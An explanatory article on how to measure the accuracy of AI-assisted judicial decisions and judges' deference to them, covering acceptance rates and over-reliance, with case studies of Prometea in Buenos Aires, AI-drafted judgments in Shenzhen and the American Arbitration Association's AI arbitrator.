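# Measuring the accuracy of AI-assisted judicial decisions and judges' deference to them

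## How a judge's acceptance of a machine's suggestion is counted

Judges in several countries now decide some of their cases with the help of a computer's proposal. The proposal may be a score that estimates whether a defendant will come back to court, a draft of the ruling, or an answer to one legal question on which the ruling depends. The judge still makes the final decision. To assess whether judges decide better this way, courts and vendors often use a single number, the share of proposals that judges accepted. For Prometea, a prosecutor's drafting tool in Buenos Aires, judges accepted 33 of 33 proposals.

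A count of the suggestions a judge accepts is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the court file looks the same whether the judge followed a suggestion after checking it, followed it without checking, or would have decided that way anyway. A *suggestion* here is any output of a system that proposes an outcome or a text to the person deciding.

### What judges receive, and how often

Researchers know most about risk assessments, which are scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Courts often turn these scores into recommendations to release or detain. The best-known American examples are COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Risk assessments use less artificial intelligence than the public debate might suggest. *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on AI and judging (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that most instruments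 in use rely on older actuarial statistics, not machine learning. The PSA, for example, weighs nine factors, and its weights appear to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers.

Language models have introduced another kind of suggestion, a draft ruling that a judge can sign, edit or discard. Other systems propose a finding on only one requirement, such as whether a claimant has filed a particular document, and leave the outcome to the judge.

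Nobody knows precisely how many judges use AI. For the United States, the best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which in December 2025 surveyed a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The margin of error is about nine points either way, according to LawNext, a legal news site. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply.

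Most of this use has little to do with suggestions. Among the 110 judges who answered the question about purpose, the most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only about five judges (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions, about two (1.8%) to make them, and about two (1.8%) to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The headline figure for AI use is also somewhat uncertain, because 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools. The list also covered only chatbots and legal research products, so a judge who read risk scores every day but used none of those products would have counted as a non-user.

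The judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and a few wrote that they did not know what their clerks did with it. In the summer of 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented material. In letters to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Wingate (2025) wrote that a clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with the draft. Both said that an early version had gone onto the docket without the usual review. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, one of which quoted state law that did not exist. Acceptance figures in many courts count judges' signatures, which do not show that anybody checked the AI-assisted text.

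### Acceptance, agreement and deference

The *acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions shown to judges that they follow in their final decisions. Any final decision that departs from the suggestion is an *override*. Experimenters who study how people use AI advice call the acceptance rate the agreement fraction. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and found that eight used the agreement fraction, often alongside the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. They conclude that neither measure captures whether people were right to rely on the advice.

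The number missing from an acceptance rate is *unaided agreement*: the share of cases in which judges who did not see the suggestion decide the same way as the system. In a court full of routine claims it may be very high, simply because the claims are routine. *Deference* is following a suggestion because the system made it, in a case the judge would otherwise have decided differently. If judges never reject a suggestion that they would have reached on their own, then, as shares of all cases,

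acceptance rate = unaided agreement + deference.

A 95% acceptance rate is compatible with no deference if judges would agree with the machine in 95% of cases unaided, and with deference in 21% of cases if they would agree in only 74%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI given that the person's own answer was different. Reliance is undefined when the two answers are the same. By this measure, the first of these courts has a reliance level of zero and the second about 81% (21 out of 26), although both would report the same 95%.

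Experimenters usually measure what people would decide without the advice by asking them to decide once alone and then again with it; 20 of the 22 studies in the review did so. In court, the suggestion is usually already in the file when the judge opens it, so there is no record of what the judge thought beforehand. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) adds that the first answer may anchor the second, so the two-step method can distort the results even where it is practical. The alternative is a comparison group of judges who decide similar cases without the system.

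Deference can make a decision worse or better. It is called *over-reliance* when a judge accepts a wrong suggestion in a case that people without the system decide correctly, and *appropriate reliance* when the judge accepts a correct suggestion in a case that people without the system decide wrongly.

Researchers do not agree on these definitions. Raees and Papangelis describe three competing schemes. In the oldest, used by about half of the studies they cover, accepting wrong advice always counts as over-reliance and accepting right advice always counts as appropriate reliance, whatever the person would have done alone. If a court's judges and software were always right independently, the court would get a perfect score for appropriate reliance even though the software had changed nothing. The definitions above are close to a newer scheme, which excludes cases where the person's first decision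 matches the advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance cannot be inferred from them. A third scheme keeps all the cases and sorts them by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Results from studies that use different schemes are not directly comparable, even when they carry the same label.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, including when the output is wrong. The term describes how a person makes decisions, so a judge with strong automation bias will still make mostly good ones if the tool is excellent.

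Deference also does not prove automation bias, since deferring can be sensible when the tool is more accurate than the judge. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, a judge working alone is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes each, both will be right in 720 and both wrong in 20, which gives the unaided agreement of 74% used above. In the other 260 they differ, with the tool right in 180 and the judge in 80. A judge who cannot tell which cases the tool has right does best to defer in all 260. This produces 180 instances of appropriate reliance, 80 of over-reliance, and a net gain of 100 correct decisions.

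Guo and colleagues generalise the idea by setting the appropriate level of reliance at whatever a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. They call it over-reliance only when people follow the AI more often than that. They also separate two ways of losing accuracy, which are following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Whether a judge is allowed to defer is a separate question. According to The Washington Times's summary, interim guidance from July 2025 advises US federal courts to be wary of delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding a case.

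### One acceptance rate, two levels of accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match a stated *reference standard*, which is whatever a decision is compared with to determine whether it is correct. In the same 1,000 two-outcome cases, the same tool is right in 900. If the judges override 50 of its suggestions, the effect on accuracy depends on how many of those 50 were wrong.

| | Every override corrects an error | Every override spoils a right answer |
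|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 900 | 850 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 50 | 0 |
| Right suggestions overridden | 0 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 85% |

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the tool's accuracy, *o* the share of suggestions that judges override, and *r* the share of those overrides that are right. Judges end up with the correct decision either by accepting a right suggestion or by overriding a wrong one. The first happens in *p* − *o*(1 − *r*) of cases, the second in *or*. Added together:

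final accuracy = *p* + *o*(2*r* − 1)

With *p* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.05, this gives 0.95 when *r* is 1 and 0.85 when *r* is 0. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the attainable range of final accuracy for any combination of tool accuracy and acceptance, which for these values is also 85% to 95%. The range can be far wider, as in their example where a tool is right in 70% of cases, people follow it in 70%, and final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%.

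The acceptance rate is 1 − *o*, so it determines how many overrides there were but not *r*, the share of them that were right. Overrides raise accuracy only if *r* is more than half, which is hard to achieve when the tool is good. A judge who overrode this tool's suggestions at random would catch an error only one time in ten, and final accuracy would drop to 86%. The formula also assumes that there are just two possible outcomes. A judge who rejects a wrong prison term may choose another wrong one, and counting that override as a correction would overstate final accuracy.

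The formula does not include how accurate judges would have been alone, so the right-hand column of the table looks like a failure but may not be one. If the judges would have been right 80% of the time unaided, they come out five points ahead even after turning fifty right answers into wrong ones. If they would have been right 97% of the time, even the left-hand column is a loss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly separate three questions about risk scores: how well the tool predicts, how it compares with unaided judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice. An answer to one does not settle the others.

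An acceptance rate becomes informative once the tool's accuracy, *p*, is known. If a tool is right 90% of the time and judges accept 95% of its suggestions, they must have accepted at least 50 wrong suggestions in every thousand cases. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) therefore treats an acceptance rate above the tool's accuracy as one possible sign of excessive reliance. Another is a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. If judges accept every suggestion, they correct no errors, and the accuracy of their final decisions is *p*.

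Experiments on AI advice in other settings give some idea of the values *r* can take. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so *r* was about 0.32. Their final accuracy was therefore roughly 64%, eleven points lower than if they had accepted everything. Random overrides would have been right 25% of the time, so participants had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but not nearly enough to match the accuracy of the advice itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar weakness on a set of 122 low-confidence questions. Participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These figures may not carry over to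 judges, who have training and a case file to consult, but also a caseload that limits their time.

### What a decision can be checked against

These calculations assume that someone can tell which suggestions were right. This is often the hardest part for court decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the legal correctness of an opinion as intrinsically difficult to measure. The available standards can also contradict each other. For example, an appeal court may uphold the detention of a defendant who would have attended every hearing.

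The standard for judging risk assessments is the defendant's *later conduct*. It does not depend on anyone's legal opinion, because a released defendant either comes to court or does not. (New arrests are a poorer measure than missed hearings, because much crime goes unreported and arrests vary with police resources.) Its weakness is that the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem called selective labels. A detained person, for example, cannot miss a court date. Even with complete data, raw accuracy can mislead when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

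In an *expert audit*, experienced lawyers re-examine the case files. They can review every decision, including those that no party contests, and assess the reasoning as well as the result. But the audit's reliability depends on the auditors. If two of them would often disagree about the same file, a judge's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the decision was correct.

*Appeal or reversal* has legal authority, since a reversal is a finding of error by a court with the power to make it. But it covers only the cases that a losing party chooses to appeal, and a party may decline to appeal because of cost or exhaustion as easily as because the judgment was correct.

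*Another judge's decision* is the easiest standard to get in quantity, because courts keep their past decisions and a program can run through thousands of them. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation in outcomes between judges, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. A system that matches one of those judges perfectly will therefore be wrong when measured against another.

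Finally, researchers can write a test case with a *legal answer fixed by design*, meaning that the law allows only one answer. They then know the correct answer before any judge sees the case, which makes *p* and *r* straightforward to calculate. But a case with one clear answer is not much like the cases in which judges most need help, and a judge who spots the machine's error in a clear case may miss it in a harder one.

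## Prometea in Buenos Aires and its 33 approved rulings

Prometea is a program that drafts the legal opinions, or *dictámenes*, in which the Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires advises courts on how to decide cases. The office began developing it in 2017 with the University of Buenos Aires and a local start-up, ZTZ Tech Group. The unit that first used it advises the city's highest court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia, on administrative and tax matters. The unit's head, Juan Gustavo Corvalán, led the project and has written much of what is publicly available about it. Corvalán (2018) reported in *Inteligencia artificial* that the unit issued 912 opinions in 2016.

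### From case number to draft opinion

The first version mostly filled in templates. A lawyer ready to draft an opinion opened Prometea by voice or chat and gave the case number and topic, such as housing. The program copied the case heading from the court's website, completed the office's template, and displayed a warning if a deadline had passed or a formal requirement was missing. Corvalán, writing in 2017, hoped to add a predictive function by the end of that year.

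In Prometea's prediction function, as Corvalán and Palumbo described it around 2019 in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, the lawyer enters the case number, receives a proposed solution within seconds, and then answers a series of questions until the document is complete. According to Corvalán's *Prometea* (2020), the program finds the lower courts' rulings in the same case, compares them with a database of earlier cases, and looks up how the matching cases ended. It then proposes the same result, assuming the facts are alike, and drafts an opinion. Staff check the draft before a prosecutor signs it and the opinion goes to the court.

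Accounts of the training material differ. According to *This AI Startup Generates Legal Papers Without Lawyers, and Suggests a Ruling* (2018), a news article reprinted by AmCham Chile, the start-up's co-founder trained the program on some 300,000 scanned court documents from 2016 and 2017, including 2,000 rulings. Corvalán instead describes an initial training set of more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's own opinions, which the team grouped by topic. In Corvalán's account, the program searches the 300,000 documents to find the lower courts' rulings. If so, closer to 4,000 documents shaped its predictions.

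The cases are mostly simple ones. The news article mentions public housing, taxi licences, and teachers who wanted their money back for classroom supplies.

### Who approved the 33

The same article, from October 2018, appears to be the earliest source for the 33 approvals. It reports that judges had approved all 33 suggested rulings and that the office was using Prometea in at least 84 other pending cases. It also explains that in Argentina prosecutors write the decisions, which judges then approve or replace with their own. That is hard to reconcile with Corvalán's description of the document as an opinion, since an opinion only advises the court. Nobody seems to have published a definition of "approved", which could mean that the judges adopted the text, accepted the reasoning, or just reached the same result.

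Later accounts disagree on who approved the 33 drafts. In a case study written with the help of AI, Apolitical, a network for public servants, states that prosecutors approved them and put them forward. If so, the figure would describe only the office's internal review, not anything judges did. Scarpa, in *Prometea*, writes that the Tribunal Superior upheld every AI-assisted opinion it received in 2018, which fits the news article, but he gives no source. The news article is probably the best guide, because it is closest to the events and names the judges explicitly.

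Even if judges did approve all 33, they saw drafts that the office's staff had already checked. The office told the 2018 article's reporter that proofreaders rarely found errors, but it didn't say how many drafts staff corrected or threw away. Any automation bias would arise first with the prosecutor, who works directly with the machine's suggestion, and there is no acceptance rate for that stage.

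It is also unclear whether the judges knew that a program had drafted the opinions. Prosecutors must review Prometea's output but need not declare that they used it, according to *Argentina*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in the country's justice system. A judge who did not know could have deferred to the prosecutor who signed the opinion, but not to the program.

There is no account of how the office chose the cases. Prometea needs a suitable template and a close precedent, so the 33 were probably among the easier files. They were also the ones the court had finished by October 2018, and cases that finish quickly may be less contested than the 84 still open. All 117 cases equal about an eighth of the number of opinions the unit issued in 2016.

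The most important missing figure is how often the court followed the office's routine opinions before Prometea. If the rate was already 95%, the court would approve 33 in a row about 18% of the time with no change in the opinions' quality. At 97%, the chance would be about 37%. Without the earlier rate, the 33 approvals cannot show that Prometea improved anything.

### How much 33 cases can establish

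A perfect score in a small sample does not imply a perfect rate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact confidence interval. To find its lower end, suppose that the court's true acceptance rate is *p* and that the cases are independent. The chance of 33 approvals in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself 33 times. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

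*p*³³ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/33) ≈ 0.894

The 33 approvals are therefore compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 89% to 100%. At the lower end, the court would reject about 96 of 912 opinions a year.

The 84 pending cases could have narrowed this range. If judges had approved all of them too, the lower limit would have risen to about 97%. A lower limit of 99% would take 368 approvals in a row. The Oxford survey describes the position in August 2025, nearly seven years after the news article, but it still lists 33 approved rulings and 84 pending cases.

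The calculation also favors the tool by assuming that the 33 cases are independent draws from the work the office wants to automate. Once a court has settled a question of housing law, it will usually decide similar cases the same way. The 33 approvals may therefore reflect only a handful of separate legal judgments, in which case the interval would understate the uncertainty.

The interval describes how often the court accepts Prometea's proposals, not how often they are correct. Prometea proposes whatever result earlier cases reached, so one would expect the court to agree with it often, and any errors in the earlier decisions would carry over.

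### The 96% success rate

The other well-known figure, a 96% success rate, describes the program's predictions, not the judges' responses to them. The earliest source appears to be Corvalán's 2020 article, where he writes that Prometea achieves this rate in housing, education and employment cases and predicts the solution in less than 20 seconds. He does not give the number of cases or explain what counted as a success.

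Later writers differ on what the 96% was measured against. The Oxford survey presents it as accuracy in predicting case outcomes, while Apolitical describes it as the rate at which the proposed outcome matched a human expert's answer in the office's own proof-of-concept testing. Scarpa adds, again without a source, that the rate started at 75% and rose through trial and error. If the team measured the final rate on the same cases it had used for the adjustments, 96% would overstate the program's accuracy on new cases.

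Corvalán does give case counts for a separate Prometea project on traffic accidents, whose scores are easy to confuse with the 96%. The question was whether something, such as the victim's own fault, had broken the causal link between the accident and the damage. The team used 400 first-instance rulings, mainly from the Province of Buenos Aires, a separate jurisdiction from the City, and from the City itself.

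| Traffic-accident test | Correct predictions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First version, on all the collected rulings | not given | 81.4% |
| After lawyers and engineers refined the keywords | 83 of 86 | 96.5% |
| Trial on cases ready for decision | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| Rulings from the City of Buenos Aires | about 189 of 258 | 73.3% |

The details make the high scores less impressive. Corvalán does not make clear whether the 86 rulings were separate from those the team used to refine the keywords. Two of the 18 trial cases were not about traffic accidents. The program sensibly referred them to a human, and the team counted both as correct predictions. In 15 of the other 16, the program correctly found no break in the causal link, and a program that always gave that answer would have done at least as well.

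The City result is the most useful of the four because it shows how the program performed in a new jurisdiction. Its success rate fell to 73.3%, although the causal link was intact in 90.7% of the City's traffic cases in the team's own survey. Corvalán attributed the result to a lack of training on City rulings and expected a rate above 90% after retraining. CIPPEC (2026), an Argentine think tank, reports that extending Prometea to new categories of case required intensive retraining and adjustment. So the success rate for one kind of case is weak evidence of the rate for another, even with the same program.

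### The developers' case for the tool

The developers do not claim that Prometea can handle hard cases. Corvalán and Palumbo divided the unit's work into 169 tasks and judged that software could do 54 completely, 41 in part and 74 not at all. They argue that lawyers spent much of their time on repetitive work, such as finding an old opinion in a similar case and saving it under a new name. A program that does this work leaves people more time for the files that need legal analysis.

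The reported time savings are large. Corvalán writes that the office can prepare 1,000 housing opinions in 45 days instead of 174. *PROMETEA*, by the UNESCO Chair at Universidad Nacional del Sur, summarises an Inter-American Development Bank report in which one type of housing case fell from 190 days to 42. Apolitical reports that monthly output rose from about 130 cases to 490. The figure of 490 may describe capacity more than actual work, since the unit's 912 opinions in 2016 average only 76 a month. Some of the improvement may also come from changes made before automation, when, according to Scarpa, the office standardised its documents and removed unnecessary steps.

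Still, even a fraction of these savings would be a good reason to use the program, as long as the opinions did not get worse. The judges' approval is weak evidence that they didn't, because judges would approve almost any competent opinion in a settled case. The risk lies in the few files that look routine but are not, where following the closest earlier case leads to the wrong result. If one file in fifty is like this, a sample of 33 has about an even chance of containing none.

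Corvalán proposes to address this risk through human review, which he says is easier because Prometea is not a "black box" and staff can trace how it reached each suggestion. But reviewers may stop tracing after they have seen dozens of correct drafts. The office could check for this by recording how often staff change the proposed result, and by having lawyers who have not seen the draft decide a sample of the same cases.

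### ChatGPT and the newer court tools

Prometea's figures are becoming less relevant as some Argentine prosecutors and judges turn to generative AI. CIPPEC reports that part of the group around Prometea has begun moving to generative AI, including ChatGPT, for preliminary legal work. The Oxford survey finds individual prosecutors using ChatGPT to analyse case law and individual judges using commercial generative AI tools to draft decisions. CIPPEC considers such tools more versatile than Prometea, but their precision, traceability and consistency harder to control.

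Prometea's older success rates cannot be applied to the prosecutors' ChatGPT-assisted work because the two systems use different methods. Prometea takes its result from earlier cases that a reviewer can look up, while a language model composes new text and may cite cases that do not exist. In August 2025, an appeal court in the province of Santa Fe admonished a lawyer for submitting invented case law of this kind. No evaluation of the prosecutors' ChatGPT-assisted work appears to be public. CIPPEC calls for stronger rules on human validation and on documenting results.

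Several provincial courts are testing their own tools. In October 2024 the highest court of San Luis approved a generative AI programme that includes IURIX Mind, an assistant that judges, court staff and lawyers can use to query case files. In La Pampa, court officials have experimented with Relmo, a ChatGPT-based chatbot that summarises rulings. They found that it handles long rulings and scattered reasoning poorly, which is useful to know but does not give an accuracy rate.

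The largest count of rulings comes from Río Negro province, where an AI system checks the paperwork in tax foreclosure cases and prepares the file for the judge. According to the Oxford survey, the system had generated nearly 6,000 rulings by September 2023, and the average case took 2.86 working days instead of 6.5. With that many rulings, the rate at which judges change the result could be estimated very precisely, but the survey reports only the time saved. San Juan's October 2024 protocol at least aims to have court staff document how they use generative AI, its limitations and its results.

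## Draft judgments in Shenzhen and draft awards in American arbitration

Prometea proposes a result before the prosecutor or judge has chosen one. In the courts of Shenzhen, China, the judge decides the case first, and a language model then writes reasons for that decision. If judges accepted most of these drafts, that would be weak evidence of deference, because they had already chosen the outcome themselves.

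### Reasons written to order

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe what is arguably the first court in the world to generate judicial opinions systematically with a language model. From their case study they draw a pattern with three steps:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
2. The model generates reasoning based on that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasoning and issues the final judgment.

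The text in step 2 is still a suggestion, but its outcome comes from the judge. If the model follows the judge's instruction, unaided agreement on the outcome is 100% and deference is zero, regardless of the decision's quality. An acceptance rate for outcomes would therefore mostly measure whether the model followed that instruction.

In this order, judges may stop doubting too early. Writing out the reasons for a decision tests it, and judges sometimes change their minds when they find that an opinion "won't write." A language model removes that check. Liu said in the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that judges can easily get the model to argue for whatever they like, so they may examine their own thinking less and become more set in their biases.

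Suppose that judges' first decisions are wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the judges write the reasons themselves, they notice and correct 20 of the mistakes, which leaves 80. If a model writes the reasons, they notice and correct only 5, which leaves 95. The court makes 15 more errors with the model, although no judge has deferred to it. The court could also truthfully report that judges kept the drafted outcome in 99.5% of cases.

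These numbers are invented, and the real effect is uncertain. Liu and Li base their concern on research in the behavioural sciences, and their own experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence. Drafts could also have the opposite effect in some cases, since a judge may spot a weak argument more easily in a draft than in her own prose. It seems plausible that reasons written to support a doubtful first decision can make a judge more likely to keep it, but we don't know how often this happens.

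The first decision may not be fully unaided either. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, from late 2024, reports that the Shenzhen system also works during the hearing, where it analyses the facts, identifies the key issues and retrieves similar judgments. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, said that in one complex case it had flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions in court. This probably helped, but it means the software had already influenced what the judge looked into before she reached the decision in step 1.

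### Whether judges will go on deciding first

Liu and Li argue that the three-step pattern is typical and will remain stable however much AI improves, because judges, not machines, are accountable for judgments. Chinese policy gives their argument some support. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court adopted the principle that AI may only assist in trials. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, restated this on 9 March 2026 and added that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

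In May 2026 Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions published their own, more specific guide to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Meng Tianyi and the same Liu who had studied the court drafted the guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026). Its basic model is "judge decides, agent executes". It requires judges to explicitly make every substantive decision on evidence, facts, law and outcome. Developers must stop agents from offering "adjudication suggestions" or conclusions with one click, and build in human confirmation at every key decision.

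Holding a judge accountable for a judgment doesn't determine when the judge decides the case, though. A judge could let the model propose a result, then read and sign it, and still bear full responsibility. The guide warns about judges who order an agent to "generate the judgment" and skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning.

Accountability could even push judges towards the AI's recommendation. In *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe FaXin, a national legal model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. They report that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record of these disagreements counts in the judge's performance review. Their source is a forthcoming manuscript by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, and the account is hard to reconcile with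 the court's public position that AI only assists. If the account is right, a judge worried about her review has a reason to follow the recommendation even when she thinks it is wrong, and the acceptance rate would partly measure pressure to conform. The rate could also rise over time without any gain in quality, because today's AI-influenced judgments become training data for later systems.

Ferrari and colleagues also describe older Chinese software that finds similar cases and can suggest outcomes and calculate expected sentences. They add that in some settings, judges who disagree with an AI ruling must explain why in writing. So the sequence Liu and Li found in Shenzhen, where the judge decides before the AI drafts, already coexists with systems that make a suggestion first. Liu and Li's prediction is best read as a claim about courts that enforce the Shenzhen sequence, as Shenzhen's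 court tries to do with its guide.

### Text kept, outcome followed and time saved

Most published figures on AI drafting in Chinese courts measure how much text a system produces or how quickly cases move. They don't measure how often judges follow a proposed outcome. The share of a draft's text that a judge keeps wouldn't show this either, because a judge can reverse the result by changing one word or keep it while rewriting every sentence.

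The Suzhou Intermediate People's Court, near Shanghai, tested AI drafting in 2023 on disputes over loans, employment and housing leases. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"* has a misleading headline, because the article says the drafts were 70% *complete*, which measures how much of the document the system can fill in. The court reported accuracy above 95%, but only for the sections that identify the parties and set out the facts, much of which staff can check against the case file. The article gives no accuracy figure for the legal reasoning or the outcome of the case.

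A similar number comes from Kunshan, a smaller city that Suzhou administers. CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* describes a civil case about whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe. After the hearing, Judge Zhao Yating generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with a single click. The figure is the machine-written share of one draft before editing. Zhao said the language still needed work but called the "reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory.

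Her mention of the outcome suggests that the draft contained one. CGTN does not report whether Zhao had told the system her decision before it produced the draft. If she had, the result she was satisfied with was her own, as in Shenzhen; otherwise the system proposed it, which would make the case more like Prometea's.

Shenzhen's figures mainly measure speed. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the provincial average. The court credits its AI system, which now covers 85 procedures and which dozens of other cities will adopt. If working hours stayed the same, judges spent about a third less time on each case than in 2024, when they averaged 495 cases. They handled roughly three cases per working day, which limits how closely they can check each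 draft.

It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the software. Newsgd's report gives Shenzhen's normal load as nearly 600 cases per judge, which would make the rise about 25%, not 50%. The two reports may count cases or judges differently. Newsgd also reports that in July to September 2024, just after the system's launch, the courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the number per judge rose by 48.5%. If both figures cover the same months and courts, the number of judges in the calculation must have fallen by about 12%, and some of the increase per judge would come from fewer judges sharing the work.

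According to the same report, the system also cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, and the courts had used it in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. Neither figure is evidence of quality. The usage rate would be the same if judges had discarded every draft.

Better evidence on speed requires a comparison with courts or judges that lack the tool. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) made such a comparison in *Courts of Tomorrow* by randomly assigning access to an AI assistant in Pakistan. For China, the closest study is Lou's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*. Lou combined courts' internal records of when they deployed AI with their judgments and livestreamed trials. He then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in courts that adopted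 a tool with the change over the same period in courts that had not.

Lou found that the reforms improved both the efficiency of trials and what he calls judicial effectiveness, without adding to judges' workload. But he studied automatic transcription of hearings and a later reform that let judges hold trials without a clerk. Neither proposes an outcome or drafts reasons, so his findings cannot be applied to AI-written judgments. A researcher with the same kind of deployment records could use his method to test whether outcomes or reversals on appeal changed after a court began generating its reasons with AI. Chinese courts already track reversals. CGTN cites official data showing that the country's three internet courts did better than traditional courts on this measure in 2023.

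### An award drafted before the arbitrator decides

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private disputes, has offered an AI Arbitrator since November 2025. Two parties in a construction dispute can choose it if the case can be decided on documents alone. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), they agree that the AI will make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises if necessary and issues as the award. Shenzhen's guide instructs developers to block this kind of suggestion.

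The American Arbitration Association's public guide, *AI Arbitrator*, describes how its tool drafts an award. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses those issues, and takes the arbitrator's feedback on the analysis. It drafts an award only after receiving this feedback, and the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part.

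The same guide says that the tool does not decide cases on its own, which is legally true because the draft has no effect until a human signs it. The guide also advertises "100% Human Judgment", explaining that a human arbitrator issues every award. This figure measures only the share of awards that a human signs, so it would still be 100% if every arbitrator signed every draft without reading it.

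The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour, the entire sum would pay for little more than six hours, including time to read the file. That can be enough to review a small dispute carefully, but it leaves little time to start again from the evidence.

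The American Arbitration Association has published very little about the accuracy of its AI arbitrator. Its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) says that developers trained the tool on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the training material included more than 1,500 cases. The launch statement also says that starting with a narrow type of dispute let the association "test and validate" the system's accuracy, but it gives no test results, sample size or reference standard.

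In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, chief operating officer Frank Rossi says that the tool's reasoning closely reflects how experienced arbitrators review cases, because such arbitrators helped to train it. This is a claim about how well the tool agrees with arbitrators who work without it. The association could test it by running the tool on finished disputes that were not in the training data and comparing its awards with the human ones. Even a good result would need to be compared with how often two arbitrators reach the same award from the same documents.

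The figures from 2026 concern time and money. The association's guide reports "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%, but does not give the number of cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report from May, notes that the tool had issued no awards as of March. The early results must therefore come from a few months of later cases, or from tests or projections.

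In a more ambitious estimate, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association expects cases to take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%. But if both sides use every ordinary deadline in the rules, their filings and the final review alone take 45 business days, or about nine weeks. A case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early, which the AI does not control.

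No figure appears to be public for how often arbitrators change the AI's draft awards, and the parties cannot work it out themselves. They see and correct the early summaries, but they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. After the award, they may request case documents, except those the association considers privileged or confidential. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. The arbitrator may correct clerical and calculation errors but cannot reopen the merits.

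In the American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, its president, Bridget McCormack, points out that human decision-makers often leave no visible trace of how they reached a result, whereas developers can build AI systems that leave one. This is a good argument for the association's side, because a stored draft is easier to inspect than an arbitrator's first thoughts. The benefit depends on whether someone outside the process can compare the draft with the award.

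### What a log would have to record

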